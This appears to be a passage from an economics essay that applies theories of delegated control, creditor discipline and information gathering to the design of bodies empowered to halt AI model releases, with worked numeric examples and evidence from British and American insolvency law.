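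### Alternatives to a biased recipient

An ordinary banker's only fault is the temptation to create surprise inflation, but Rogoff's banker has the wrong preferences about everything, including shocks. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes a narrower remedy. The government sets the banker's inflation target below the best rate for society by exactly the amount the temptation would add. If unemployment doesn't persist from one period to the next, this works better than choosing a banker who puts extra weight on inflation. In the simplified example, an ordinary banker with a target of minus one point would produce average inflation of zero and employment swings of one point. Society's loss would be 3.00, compared with 3.47 under the best biased banker.

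The equivalent for an AI developer might be a fine. The selective recipient would still receive control, but the developer would be fined 0.25 whenever a model meets the trigger. The developer would then lose 0.5 from stopped models and 0.25 from the fine each time, which makes the required 0.75. The developer would take care, and the recipient would wrongly stop no models. The fine looks like a clear improvement on the strict recipient.

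But someone has to set the fine in advance. Suppose the next model is worth 3 and care costs 0.9. Meeting the trigger must now cost the developer at least 2.25. The selective recipient with the old fine imposes only 1.75, while the strict recipient imposes 3. A halt automatically costs the developer more when the model is worth more, whereas someone has to keep revising a fine. Fines also work badly on a developer that can't pay them or that cares more about being first than about money.

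*Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, by Herrendorf and Lockwood, defends the biased banker on partly similar grounds. In their model, people agreeing on wages know something about the coming shock, so the temptation to inflate varies from one occasion to the next. A government that can't adjust its instructions to every situation may want a banker who gives extra weight to keeping inflation low, even if it can also use targets and contracts. So the best argument for a biased recipient is probably that the designers don't know enough to write a good rule or set a good fine.

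### Bargains that remove the threat

Renegotiation lets the parties avoid a wasteful halt, but it can remove the incumbent's reason to take care. Hart considers this objection to his own example. When the manager underpays, the shareholder loses more from intervention than the creditor gains, so the shareholder would rather pay the creditor not to intervene. A manager who expects that will keep the cash, so the debt no longer disciplines him.

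Hart replies that the outcome depends on who moves last. If the shareholder must decide whether to pay the creditor before the manager decides how much to hand over, she will offer nothing, because she knows the manager will then pay in full to avoid intervention. Hart considers this order as plausible as the reverse. His argument suggests that a designer who wants discipline should restrict bargaining after the trigger and worry less about bargaining before it.

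The recipient's own stake also affects whether it gives in. In the earlier debt example, the creditor owed 60 preferred liquidation, so its threat to close the firm would be credible unless someone made it a better offer. The creditor owed 120 preferred to continue, so the same threat from it would be a bluff. A recipient that gets a large share of the gains from continuing is therefore poor at discipline, even if it is better at deciding which firms to save.

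Bargaining doesn't always remove the threat, however. Suppose the strict recipient will let an acceptable model through if the developer agrees to restrictions on it. If those restrictions remove half of the model's value, a developer that meets the trigger loses 0.5 from the unacceptable models and 0.25 from the acceptable ones, for a total of 0.75, and it still takes care. If they remove only a fifth of the value, the total loss falls to 0.6 and the developer no longer takes care. So a recipient can bargain and still give the developer a reason to take care, as long as the restrictions remove enough of the model's value.

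Secret deals are harder to control. Tirole (2000), in *Corporate Governance*, describes a monitor whose job is to find out early whether a project is going well. The monitor gets options to buy shares at a price that makes them worth exercising only after good news, and the entrepreneur earns a reward when the monitor exercises them. This is meant to give the monitor a reason to investigate and the entrepreneur a reason to work. But the entrepreneur can bribe the monitor to exercise the options regardless of the news, which removes both reasons. The bribe can be small if information is easy to gather, because the monitor then needs only a small profit from the options and gives up little by misusing them.

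Tirole suggests that companies may tie managers' pay to the share price, instead of relying on one appointed monitor, because a whole market is much harder to corrupt. A single recipient with the power to stop an AI model is more like the appointed monitor. Even without money, a job offer or continued access to the developer's models might be enough to corrupt that recipient.

Discipline can also come from incentives that survive renegotiation. In *Moral Hazard and Capital Structure Dynamics*, Dewatripont, Legros and Matthews study a start-up whose investor can see how hard the entrepreneur works but can't prove it in court. The two can rewrite their contract. Assuming that the entrepreneur's losses are limited and that the investor never earns less when profits are higher, they find that debt and convertible debt (debt that the lender can exchange for shares) give the entrepreneur the strongest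 incentive to work, whichever side has the bargaining power. This result concerns how the parties divide profits, so it is weak evidence that a threat to close the firm would also survive renegotiation.

### When care doesn't affect the trigger

A threat to stop models can't improve conduct that has no effect on the trigger. If care cut the chance of meeting the trigger only from 50% to 45%, it would be worth 0.05 to the developer even under the strict recipient, far less than the 0.3 the developer gives up by taking it. The developer would take no care, and the strict recipient would wrongly stop 25% of all models for no benefit. On these numbers, care must cut the chance by at least 30 percentage points for any recipient to induce it by stopping models.

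Tirole's general principle is that managers' pay should depend only on things they can influence. An AI trigger based on what a model can do may break this rule. Better security and closer monitoring don't make a model worse at finding software flaws, so a developer that invests in them can still reach a threshold like OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity. Such a trigger may discourage a developer from building the dangerous ability, but it gives little reason to build good safeguards. To encourage those, the halt would have to depend partly on the safeguards themselves.

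Accepting a biased recipient can be worthwhile even when it has no effect on effort, because it may bring in people who would otherwise refuse to take part. In Tirole's model of this, investors can force a change that raises profits but hurts the entrepreneur by more than the profits gained, such as selling a division she loves. The following numbers fit his model. A project costs 50 and pays 100 if it succeeds, and it has a 60% chance of success if the entrepreneur works properly. She has 10, so investors must supply the other 40. They must leave her 40 of the 100 to keep her working properly. Their expected return is then 0.6 × 60, or 36, which is less than the 40 they would put in, so they refuse.

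If investors have the right to force the sale, they expect 0.7 × 60, or 42, because the sale raises the chance of success to 70%. They therefore agree to pay. The sale is wasteful, since it adds 10 in expected profit while the entrepreneur loses 15 in private benefits, but the investors' right to force it allows a project with a net value of 5 to go ahead. A developer might accept a strict safety body for a similar reason, if governments or large customers wouldn't trust it without one. That argument would justify strictness as a way to gain permission, and it would need evidence that the permission depends on the strictness.

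### When rivals carry on

Stopping one model prevents less harm if other developers keep going. If rivals would cause 75 of the 100 units of harm anyway, the right threshold rises from about 1% to about 3.8%. If the halt also puts a less careful company in the lead, so that stopping does 2 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 7.4%. A body that still stops at 1% under these conditions has become biased toward stopping because the conditions changed, even though its behavior did not.

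Competition has a less predictable effect on discipline. Safety work takes time, and delay hurts a developer more in a race. If this raises the cost of care from 0.3 to 0.5, care is worthwhile only if meeting the trigger costs the developer at least 1.25, which is more than even the strict recipient imposes. But a halt in a race may also hurt more than the loss of one model, because customers who leave may not return. If that raises the cost of a halt to 1.5, care is worthwhile again.

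In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change has some logic, since a pause by a company without such a lead might well do little for safety. But it is also what we would expect from Rogoff's argument, because the pledge was a developer's promise about its own future conduct, and the developer could rewrite it when keeping it became burdensome.

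Giving the decision to a stricter outsider would make such a pledge more believable, but rivals could still take the lead during a halt. A recipient with authority over every leading developer would address both problems, because a halt would no longer give the lead to a developer that ignored the danger.

### Irreversible harm is a different argument

Some harms can't be undone. People often cite this to defend a cautious safety body, and it is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't require the party that receives control to be biased.

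If a model has a 0.5% chance of causing an irreversible harm of 100, releasing it now is worth about 0.5 on average. A short pause for testing, as described earlier, is worth about 0.9 after subtracting 0.1 for the delay, so an unbiased recipient waits. If the developer could instead withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble and limit the harm to 5, releasing it now would be worth about 0.97, and the same recipient would release it.

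A halt to wait for further testing is justified by the facts at the time, whatever the developer did earlier. A halt meant to discipline developers stops a model that the recipient may know is acceptable, so it can be justified only by how the prospect of it affects developers' earlier conduct. Evidence that developers ignore the threat of such a halt would therefore remove the case for a biased recipient but not the case for waiting. The case for waiting weakens if further testing won't reveal anything, and the recipient then has to compare releasing the model with stopping it permanently.

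People can easily count irreversibility twice when they set a stopping threshold. The harm of 100 should already include the fact that nobody can undo it, and the 1% threshold follows from that figure. Someone who wants the recipient to stop at 0.1% because extinction or a pandemic is permanent should first explain why 100 was too low. If the harm is 1,000, then 0.1% is the unbiased threshold, and any stricter threshold needs a separate justification based on how it changes what developers do.

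## What the recipient knows, and how bias affects what it learns

To set a correct stopping threshold, the recipient needs an estimate of what would be lost by stopping. To tell which side of the threshold a model falls on, it needs an estimate of the danger. It also needs operating know-how if it wants to do anything besides stop or continue. A recipient may have some of this knowledge without the rest. A laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities may not know what hospitals would do with one. An economist may know what a release is worth but be unable to interpret the test results. Neither may be able to build the filter that would make the release safe.

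### One test and a clear result

With the earlier stakes, a benefit of 1 and a harm of 100, releasing a model that has a 2% chance of being harmful is worth −1.02 on average. An unbiased recipient with no other information therefore stops it.

Now suppose a test misses 10% of harmful models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 such models, 2,000 are harmful and 98,000 are harmless. The test clears 200 of the harmful models and 88,200 of the harmless ones, so a cleared model has a 200 in 88,400 chance of being harmful, or about 0.23%. That is well below 1%, so the unbiased recipient continues when a model is cleared. Averaged over all the models, including the flagged ones, which it stops, this policy is worth 0.882 − 0.2 = 0.682.

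A recipient with a threshold of 0.1%, such as the one that gives the benefit a tenth of its proper weight, stops the cleared model anyway and gets 0. An unbiased recipient that never saw the test, or couldn't understand it, also stops the model and gets 0, so an outsider who sees only the halts can't tell whether the recipient was biased or uninformed.

Explaining the existing test to the ignorant recipient would be enough to change its decision. The biased recipient would accept a clear result only if the test's miss rate were below about 4.4%, whereas an unbiased recipient that understood the test would accept one with a miss rate of up to 44%. It would also help if recipients wrote down their estimate of the risk before deciding. If a recipient writes 0.23% and then stops, that shows its threshold for stopping is no higher than 0.23%.

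Underestimating the benefit of release can lead to the same halt. If a recipient cares fully about the benefit but believes it is 0.1 when it is really 1, its threshold is also about 0.1%. After a clear result from this test, release is right as long as the benefit exceeds about 0.23, so the recipient goes wrong only if it underestimates the benefit by a factor of more than four. That could easily happen with a new technology, because the developer knows the most about the benefit but has a reason to exaggerate it, and many of the people who would gain from the model have never used it.

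### A creditor who knows everything except how to run the firm

*A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, 1991) isolates operating know-how by assuming the creditor knows everything except how to run the firm. Nothing in the model is uncertain, and both sides know what the firm will earn with and without its entrepreneur. She can leave at the start of any period, and if she defaults, the creditor can take the buildings and machines but not her skill.

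In an example that fits their model, a firm will last two more years. If the entrepreneur stays, it earns nothing in the first year and 20 in the second. Without her, the assets would bring in 6 a year, or 12 in total. She has just defaulted, and the creditor must decide what to do.

Keeping the firm open is worth more than liquidating it, so she would like to promise him, say, 15 of the 20 it will earn in the second year. But when that year starts, she can threaten to leave unless he accepts less. In the bargaining game that Hart and Moore use, they would then split the 20 equally, so her promise is worth only 10 to him, whatever the contract says. He therefore liquidates the firm for 12, knowing that this destroys 8 in value. She could save the firm if she had a little over 2 in savings to add to her offer.

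(With no uncertainty and a well-chosen contract, Hart and Moore's investors foresee the problem, and the result is that some profitable projects never find funding. Wasteful liquidation occurs when the parties chose a bad contract or when returns are uncertain.)

The loss depends on how hard the entrepreneur is to replace. Hart and Moore point out that "liquidation" can include hiring a replacement, in which case liquidation is worth whatever the firm earns after paying that person. If a replacement could earn the firm the same 20 for a wage of 4, the creditor would hire her and collect 16, and the firm would stay open.

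A safety body that takes control of a model may not get the engineers who know how to restrict it. In the earlier example, restricted release was worth about 0.39 and unrestricted release about −1. Suppose that only the developer can maintain the restrictions, and that the body can't withdraw the model later. The body should then agree to restricted release only if it is at least 72% sure that the developer will keep the restrictions working. More testing of the model won't settle whether the developer will do so. It would help the body to have its own engineers or the power to withdraw the model.

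### Formal and real authority

Lack of know-how pushes a recipient toward stopping. Lack of information can push it the other way, toward approving whatever the incumbent proposes.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects whose value neither knows at first. Each can put effort into finding out, and the boss can always overrule the subordinate. But if only the subordinate has found out anything, the boss approves his proposal, so he has real authority even though she keeps formal authority. She approves it because his favorite project, even if it isn't hers, is better for her than no project, and choosing one at random could be disastrous.

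Anything that prevents the boss from learning gives the subordinate more real authority. The boss may have too many people to supervise, or the decision may be urgent. Aghion and Tirole mention outside thesis examiners, who usually have to accept a thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. A board that first sees a safety report in the week of a planned release is in much the same position.

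Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's favorite project never leaves the boss worse off than doing nothing, which is why she is willing to approve it. They relax this assumption in a footnote. If one of the plausible projects would cause her a loss, and she can check the subordinate's evidence, she approves only after he has shown that his proposal isn't the harmful one.

AI releases look more like the case in the footnote. An unbiased body that knows only that a model has a 2% chance of being harmful will not approve it on the developer's word, unless it trusts the developer enough to lower its estimate of the risk below 1%. So the overload that makes Aghion and Tirole's boss too permissive would tend to make this body too strict. If an overloaded safety body approves everything, either it trusts the developer a great deal or it has another motive, such as avoiding the developer's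 complaints.

A boss who knows more isn't always better off, because her subordinate searches harder when he expects to get his way. Suppose his favorite project is worth 0.8 to her, her own favorite is worth 1, and his chance of finding out what the projects are worth equals her chance of not finding out, as it would in a simple model of effort. If she never learns, he always does, and she gets 0.8. If she learns 40% of the time, he learns only 60% of the time, and she gets 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.69, before counting her own effort. She does better than if she knew nothing only when she is informed more than 75% of the time.

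The subordinate can also make it easier or harder for the boss to investigate. In the model, he helps her only if her favorite project gives him a large enough share of what he would get from his own. If he learns the truth 60% of the time, for instance, that share must exceed 60%. A recipient whose aims differ sharply from the incumbent's should therefore expect less help in understanding what it controls, so bias can leave it ignorant even if it would like to learn.

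### More control on paper, less interference

Venture capital contracts often give formal authority to the less informed party, even though real authority may go to whoever has the information. Dessein (2004), in *Information and Control in Ventures and Alliances*, explains this by treating control as a signal.

In his model, the entrepreneur knows more about her project than the investor does. Partway through, both see news about it, and an investor with control can then restructure the project, which ends the entrepreneur's private benefit. An entrepreneur who thinks her project is good expects good news, so she loses little by giving the investor control. One who knows her project will fail expects to lose much more. Offering control is therefore a way for an entrepreneur to show that her interests agree with the investor's.

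Suppose a successful project pays 100, a failed one pays nothing, and restructuring pays a guaranteed 40. The investor will interfere if he thinks the chance of success is below 40%. The news he receives is informative but unreliable.

| News | Projects that would succeed | Projects that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 70% | 10% |
| Mediocre | 20% | 40% |
| Bad | 10% | 50% |

If the entrepreneur knows only slightly more than the investor, her offer of control might raise his estimate of success to 50%. Mediocre news then lowers it to 33%, and he interferes. If she knows much more, the same offer might raise his estimate to 70%. Mediocre news then lowers it only to 54%, so he interferes only after bad news.

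Entrepreneurs with failing projects can exploit that trust. Suppose they stay away only if they face at least a 50% chance of interference. An investor who reacts to mediocre news would interfere in 90% of failing projects, so he needs control only 56% of the time, but an investor who ignores mediocre news would interfere in only half of them, so he needs control all the time. Yet this second investor interferes in just 10% of the projects that would have succeeded, compared with 17% for the first. As the investor's disadvantage in information grows, he gets more formal control but interferes in fewer good projects.

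The percentages of control represent clauses that give the investor control in some circumstances. Dessein finds that when a contract can tie control to performance, control should shift to the investor after bad results, because this deters bad entrepreneurs while reducing mistaken interference in good projects.

Dessein cites Kaplan and Strömberg's finding that venture capitalists are more likely to control the board and the vote in companies that have no revenue yet. He also cites Josh Lerner and Robert Merges's study of 200 biotechnology alliances, which found that research firms kept less control when the project was at an early stage. Both findings fit the theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that investors demand more protection when they know less. They concern the rights investors hold, so they don't test the prediction that investors interfere less.

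A developer that invites a strict safety body to decide on its releases might be showing confidence in its models in the same way, so a body that rarely stops a release isn't necessarily weak. But the invitation is informative only if the body would catch enough dangerous models to deter a careless developer from making it. A careless developer can safely invite a body that can't understand the tests. Control that the law imposes on every developer isn't a sign of confidence either, because no developer chose it. The body also has less room to trust the developer than the investor has to trust the entrepreneur in Dessein's model. The investor in the example leaves the entrepreneur alone at a 54% chance of success, but a body facing a harm of 100 and a benefit of 1 must be 99% sure that a model is safe before allowing its release.

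### Why a tough creditor doesn't look

So far the recipient has either had the test or not. Whether it would make the effort to get one depends on how likely the result is to change its decision. In the table below, the developer's threshold is 9% because it counts all of the benefit but only a tenth of the harm. The test is the one that misses 10% of harmful models.

| Decision-maker | Without the test | With the test | What the test is worth to it |
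|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient with a threshold of 0.1% | Stops | Stops | 0 |
| Unbiased recipient | Stops | Continues after a clear result | 0.682 |
| Developer with a threshold of 9% | Continues | Stops after a flag | 0.082 |

A bias in either direction can remove most of a decision-maker's reason to learn. This test is worth nothing to the strict recipient, and even a perfect one would be worth only about 0.1 to it. The developer has little interest in the test either, although making the developer stop flagged models would be worth 1.70 to everyone combined.

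Gümbel and White (2002), in *The Good Cop and the Bad Cop*, apply this reasoning to creditors. A claimant tough enough to close a firm has a payoff that varies little with the firm's performance, so it gains little by finding out how well the firm might do. They conclude that the firm also needs a shareholder, who does gain from finding out.

Suppose a firm will be worth 100 if it succeeds and 40 if it fails, while closing it now raises 60. The firm succeeds 70% of the time if the manager works hard. He cares only about keeping his job, so he works hard only if there is at least a 40% chance that someone will discover the firm's true prospects in time to close it.

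A single owner who thinks the manager has worked hard expects the firm to be worth 82, so she keeps it open unless she learns that it will fail. Learning the truth saves her 20 in the 30% of cases where the firm will fail, which is worth 6 on average.

Suppose instead that a creditor has a claim of 60 and the right to close the firm, and a shareholder gets the rest. The creditor can get its 60 by closing the firm and can never get more, so it closes the firm unless the shareholder proves that the firm will succeed. With proof, the shareholder gets 40 in the 70% of cases where the firm is good, which is worth 28 on average. Without proof, she gets nothing. If each extra point of certainty costs more than the last, at a plausible rate, the single owner will discover the truth 15% of the time, which is too rarely to make the manager work, and the shareholder will discover it 70% of the time,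 which is often enough.

The creditor will mistakenly close 21% of all firms, because the shareholder found no proof that they would succeed. Even so, the two investors together expect to get about 70 after paying for the investigation, so they would fund a firm that costs 65. A single owner would expect the manager to be idle. If idleness cuts the chance of success to 20%, she can expect to get only about 61, so she wouldn't fund the firm.

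This arrangement depends on how the shareholder can report what she finds. Gümbel and White assume at first that she can hide bad news but can't invent good news. The creditor closes the firm whenever she is silent, so hiding bad news doesn't help her. If nobody can check her claims, she has to back them with money, for instance by buying more shares.

The shareholder and the creditor can also bargain. A shareholder who has found nothing still thinks the firm is worth 82 on average, so she will try to buy out the creditor. If she can always set the price, she no longer loses anything from the threat of closure and searches only as hard as the single owner did. If each side is equally likely to set the price, she discovers the truth about 43% of the time, which is barely enough to keep the manager working.

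Gümbel and White note that any arbitrator who would reliably close the firm could take the creditor's place, even one with no money in the firm, although they doubt that anyone would delegate the decision to a party without a stake. A safety body is roughly that kind of arbitrator, so their argument suggests that it can be strict and gather little information itself without much harm, as long as someone else has a reason to look for evidence and a way to prove what they find.

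### A strict rule and a strict board

Li (2001), in *A Theory of Conservatism*, shows how a demanding standard can lead the decision-makers themselves to gather more evidence. When members of a group must each put in their own effort to gather evidence but share the benefit of a better decision, they all gather too little. The group can counter this by committing to reject the option it favors unless the evidence for that option is strong. It will then sometimes reject that option even though the evidence weakly supports it.

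In a cruder version of his argument, a model has a 0.5% chance of being harmful. Each member of a safety board feels a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm, and running the earlier test takes effort that lowers a member's payoff by 0.05.

| Board | Without the test | What the test is worth to a member |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased members, no special rule | Releases | 0.035 |
| Unbiased members who must stop any untested model | Stops | 0.085 |
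| Members who give the benefit a tenth of its weight | Stops | 0.004 |

With no special rule, the board would release the model untested, which is worth 0.495. The test would raise that to about 0.85, but a member would get only a tenth of the improvement, which is too little to justify the effort, so nobody runs it. Under the strict rule, the board can release nothing without the test, so a member who runs it gains a tenth of 0.85, which is enough to justify the effort.

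The biased board also stops every untested model, but its members have almost no reason to run the test because they don't mind stopping the model. The strict rule gives unbiased members a reason to test, since they regret every needless halt and can avoid it only by finding evidence. Li's argument therefore supports imposing a strict rule more than it supports appointing members who favor stopping. Someone still has to hold the board to the rule, because unbiased members would prefer to release this model if nobody had tested it.

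The direction of Li's rule also depends on how risky the model is. Li and Suen (2009), in *Decision-making in Committees*, call a member biased toward an option if that member would choose it with no new evidence. By that definition, a safety board that is unbiased in the sense used so far is biased toward releasing a model with a 0.5% risk and toward stopping one with a 2% risk. For the riskier model, a conservative rule in Li's sense would require stronger evidence for *stopping*. That might make the members test harder, but the board would lose an average of 1.02 each time it released such a model untested. So Li's argument for leaning toward stopping applies mainly to models that already look fairly safe.

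### Advisers who disagree

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser who wants the same thing as the decision-maker but holds a different opinion about the facts. He can put effort into finding evidence and can hide what he finds, but he can't falsify it.

In the model, the decision-maker picks a number, and her loss is the square of its distance from an unknown truth. Suppose her belief about the truth is centered on 0 and the adviser's is centered on 2, each with a variance of 2. A study would reveal the truth with an error that also has a variance of 2.

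The adviser expects an average loss of 6 if she decides without the study, with 2 from uncertainty and 4 from what he considers her mistaken initial opinion. If she sees the study, she will move halfway from her opinion to its result, and he expects the loss to fall to 2, with 1 from each source. The study is therefore worth 4 to him. It would be worth only 1 to an adviser who agreed with her, since he would expect it to reduce the uncertainty but not to correct her opinion.

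This calculation assumes that the adviser shows her the result. He may want to hide a result that mildly contradicts his view, because it would move her away from what he still thinks is right. She knows this, so she becomes suspicious when he shows her nothing, which gives him another reason to find evidence. Che and Kartik call this the motive to avoid prejudice.

An adviser who disagrees more with the decision-maker puts in more effort but also conceals more. Che and Kartik find that the decision-maker should choose an adviser who disagrees with her at least a little. A slight disagreement causes almost no concealment and still gives the adviser a noticeable reason to persuade her.

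A slight difference in preferences may not help in the same way. An adviser who shares the decision-maker's opinion but wants her to choose a higher number doesn't expect evidence to move her upward on average, so he has less reason to look for it. For AI, this suggests that a developer will work harder to produce evidence for a body that honestly thinks the developer's models are riskier than the developer does than for one that shares the developer's estimate but fears blame.

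In Che and Kartik's model, an adviser without authority can influence the decision only through his evidence. Handing him the decision can weaken his effort, because he no longer has anyone to persuade. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, giving a subordinate authority makes him search harder, because his boss can no longer overrule him and waste his work. A developer looking for a new product is probably more like the subordinate, and one trying to show that a finished model is safe is more like the adviser.

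### Whether anyone can meet the standard

These theories reach different conclusions partly because they make different assumptions about who looks for evidence. A bias toward stopping makes the recipient less inclined to look, but it can make others look harder if they would lose something if the recipient stops and can find evidence that would change its decision.

A final version of the test example shows how important that last condition is. The model again has a 2% chance of being harmful, and the test still wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, but now the developer chooses the test and pays more for one with a lower miss rate.

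An unbiased body will accept any test with a miss rate of up to 44%, so the developer buys one that is only just good enough. The body then releases so many dangerous models that the arrangement is worth about 0. A body with a threshold of 0.1% requires a miss rate below 4.4%. If the developer can meet that limit, the arrangement is worth about 0.79. If the best available test misses 10%, the developer can't satisfy this body and has no reason to buy a test, so the body stops every model. In that case, a body with a threshold of 0.23% would do better, because the developer would buy the best available test and the arrangement would be worth 0.682.

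So strictness helps until the standard exceeds what testers can deliver, after which it stops producing evidence. An unbiased body could promise to accept only the best available test, but the promise would fail like the central bank's, because the body would still consider release worthwhile after a clear result from a test that misses 20%.

The body also needs to know about results the developer doesn't report. If the developer runs the 10% test three times, with independent errors, and reports only a clear result, the remaining risk is about 0.55% rather than 0.23%. In Che and Kartik's terms, the body should be suspicious of a single clear result from a developer that could easily have run more tests.

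Adding a second investigator may help less than it seems. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, find that under certain assumptions about the experts' preferences, each expert puts in less effort when the other puts in more. It may be better to give the investigators opposite jobs. Li and Suen describe an argument by Dewatripont and Tirole that it costs less to motivate two competing advocates than one investigator who must make the case for both sides, but Li and Suen add that this advantage may shrink if the advocates can keep their findings private. For an AI release, the developer could be required to prove that the model is safe, while an outside evaluator earns a reward for finding dangers.

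## What creditors do when they take control of a firm

Theory predicts that lenders who can recover their money by closing a firm will close too many firms, and that lenders who would rather keep a firm open may not know how to run it. In 2003, a new British law began to remove insolvent companies from their main lender's control, which came close to a test of these predictions.

### Receivers and administrators

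Before the Enterprise Act 2002, a British bank usually secured its lending with a floating charge, a claim over everything the company owned. If the company defaulted, the bank could appoint a receiver, an outside professional who took over the directors' powers and worked for that bank alone. From 15 September 2003, the Act largely replaced receivers with administrators, who come from the same profession but owe duties to all the creditors. Administrators must try to rescue the company or, failing that, get more for its creditors than an immediate closure would. They put their plans to a creditors' vote within ten weeks.

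Armour, Hsu and Walters (2006), in *The Costs and Benefits of Secured Creditor Control in Bankruptcy*, compared 102 receiverships that began before the change with 182 administrations that began after it. They drew the cases at random from official notices and took the figures from reports that receivers and administrators must file. To allow for differences in size, they measured proceeds and costs against the directors' estimate of what the assets were worth at the start.

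| | Receivership | Administration |
|---|---|---|
| Proceeds from assets, as a share of the estimate | 78% | 98% |
| Direct costs, as a share of the estimate | 28% | 49% |
| Left after costs | 50% | 49% |
| Share of all creditors' claims repaid | 21% | 21% |
| Firms that kept trading during the case | 32% | 25% |
| Firms sold at least partly as working businesses | 45% | 42% |

Administrators raised much more from the assets, but fees and other costs absorbed almost exactly the extra amount. Unsecured creditors, whom the reform was supposed to help, recovered 0.6% of their claims instead of 0.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Armour and colleagues reached the same conclusion about net recoveries in a later version with 340 cases.

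The extra proceeds came from cases where the assets were worth more than the secured debt, which is when, in theory, a bank will be slack. In those cases, administrators raised at least 60% more than receivers had, after adjusting for the firm's size, the length of the case and a few other factors. Armour and colleagues found no reliable difference when the assets were worth less than the secured debt, so that the secured lenders stood to gain from every extra pound.

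Costs also rose mainly where the secured lenders were safely covered. Bankers said in interviews that they appoint insolvency professionals often enough to negotiate a bulk rate. Scattered suppliers, each with little at stake, accept a higher rate. Armour and colleagues suspect that administrators worked harder to raise money partly because so much of it would go to their own fees. If so, the reform gave control to a party that favored itself instead of the bank.

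The results on closures give the theory little support. If banks had been closing viable firms, taking control away from the banks should have kept more firms open, but the share of firms sold at least partly as working businesses fell slightly. The samples are small, so chance could have hidden an increase, though one of more than about nine percentage points is unlikely given the counts.

The comparison has several weaknesses:

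- Banks still chose most administrators and still decided whether a firm got further funding, so less control changed hands than the law implies.

- Lenders with charges from before the reform could go on appointing receivers, so the early administrations may have been unusual cases.

- The sample left out cases that were unfinished in February 2006. That removes slow administrations in particular, and it may exaggerate how much faster they were (an average of 356 days, compared with 622 for receiverships).

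- Nobody knows which of these firms would have been worth more open than closed. Similar closure rates before and after the reform could mean that banks were choosing well or that administrators made the same mistakes.

### What banks did before calling a receiver

Firms reach a receiver only after their bank has given up on them, so data on insolvencies would not show whether a bank was closing sound firms or saving many. In *Financial Distress and Bank Restructuring of Small to Medium Size UK Companies*, Franks and Sussman (2002) studied the stage before receivership, using three British banks' private files on 542 small and medium-sized firms that got into trouble in 1997 and 1998.

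When a branch became worried about a borrower, it sent the firm to a rescue unit at head office. About a third of the 542 firms went back to their branch. Slightly under a third went into formal insolvency, and the rest either moved to another bank or were still in the unit when the data ended. Franks and Sussman could trace 59 of the firms that moved, and 47 of those were still operating in 2001. The banks did not close every firm at the first sign of trouble, and even the firms that ended in insolvency had spent an average of about five months in the unit.

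However, the banks used those months to get their money out. Their loans to firms in the rescue units shrank by between 31% and 44% on average, depending on the bank. Franks and Sussman found only one case in which a bank forgave any debt. Suppliers' lending to the same firms grew by between 11% and 33% on average, though most of that growth came from a minority of firms. The transfer to the unit was confidential, so suppliers may not have known that the bank was worried. The banks may have been protecting themselves more than the firms while they waited, so the five months are weaker evidence of patience than they appear to be.

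When firms failed, the banks recovered about three-quarters of their loans on average. At the one bank with usable data on other creditors, the median supplier recovered nothing.

The banks also used their control to move money from other creditors to themselves. The tax authorities were paid before a bank from assets under its floating charge, but after it from assets under a fixed charge, such as a building. A bank could therefore gain if its receiver charged the costs of the case mainly to the floating charge. In 33 of 35 receiverships, the receiver charged more of the costs to the floating charge than its share of the assets would justify. The shift amounted to 5.8% of the money recovered. This is good evidence that banks put their own recovery first, but it doesn't show whether they closed too many firms, because a bank can shift costs onto the taxpayer without closing a firm.

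Franks and Sussman tried to test for excessive closure directly. Under the theory, a bank should become more willing to close a firm as its collateral covers more of the loan, at least until the loan is fully covered. Beyond that point, the bank may prefer to keep a profitable customer, since the collateral protects it while it waits. The estimates for one bank were in the predicted direction but too imprecise to rule out chance. Franks and Sussman describe their evidence on whether banks neglect distressed firms as mixed, which seems fair. They had no comparison group of firms under different rules, and the economy was doing well at the time, so banks may have had more reason than usual to wait.

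### Large American firms

Better evidence that sound firms get closed comes from the United States. In Chapter 11, the procedure for reorganizing an insolvent firm, managers usually stay in charge while creditors negotiate a plan and vote on it. In *Do the Right Firms Survive Bankruptcy?*, Antill (2019) examined whether this process led to the right outcome for large firms. For each firm, he estimated how much creditors as a group could expect to recover if it survived and if it was liquidated.

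The effect of liquidation is hard to measure because each firm has only one outcome, and the liquidated firms were probably weaker to begin with. To address this, Antill uses the random assignment of cases to judges within a district in the 2022 version of the paper. Judges handle similar cases differently, so comparing firms that drew different judges helps separate the effect of liquidation from the firms' weakness.

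Antill estimates that wrongful liquidations, which this report calls false halts, are frequent and cost creditors billions of dollars a year. He found very few missed halts, in which a firm survived when it should have been liquidated. Both findings are what the theory of the impatient creditor would suggest.

But managers, rather than creditors, often made these mistakes. Wrongful liquidations were concentrated in "363 sales", made under section 363 of the bankruptcy code, which lets managers sell assets or a whole firm without creditors' approval. Antill suggests that managers may have been helping senior lenders or hoping for a job with the buyer. The Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2021) points out that senior lenders benefit from a quick sale because it repays them before the assets can lose value. So the bias in the theory may well be present, but it would work through managers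 and be worst where creditors as a group get no vote. The link between 363 sales and wrongful liquidations is only an association, since managers may choose these sales for firms that differ in ways the model doesn't account for.

Antill also uses "liquidation" more broadly than usual, to include selling the whole firm as a working business. A liquidation that he counts as wrongful may therefore leave the firm operating and its staff employed. He judges liquidations by how much creditors recover, which might not match how workers or customers fare.

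*Bankruptcy as Filtering Failure*, which covers large public bankruptcies from 1981 to 2010, points in the other direction. Firms trailed their industries by as much after bankruptcy as before it, and the paper concludes that Chapter 11 fails to separate viable firms from hopeless ones. This need not contradict Antill. Suppose similar firms are worth 100, while the bankrupt one is worth 70 if it continues and 60 if it is sold. Its creditors should keep it open even though it is worth less than its peers.

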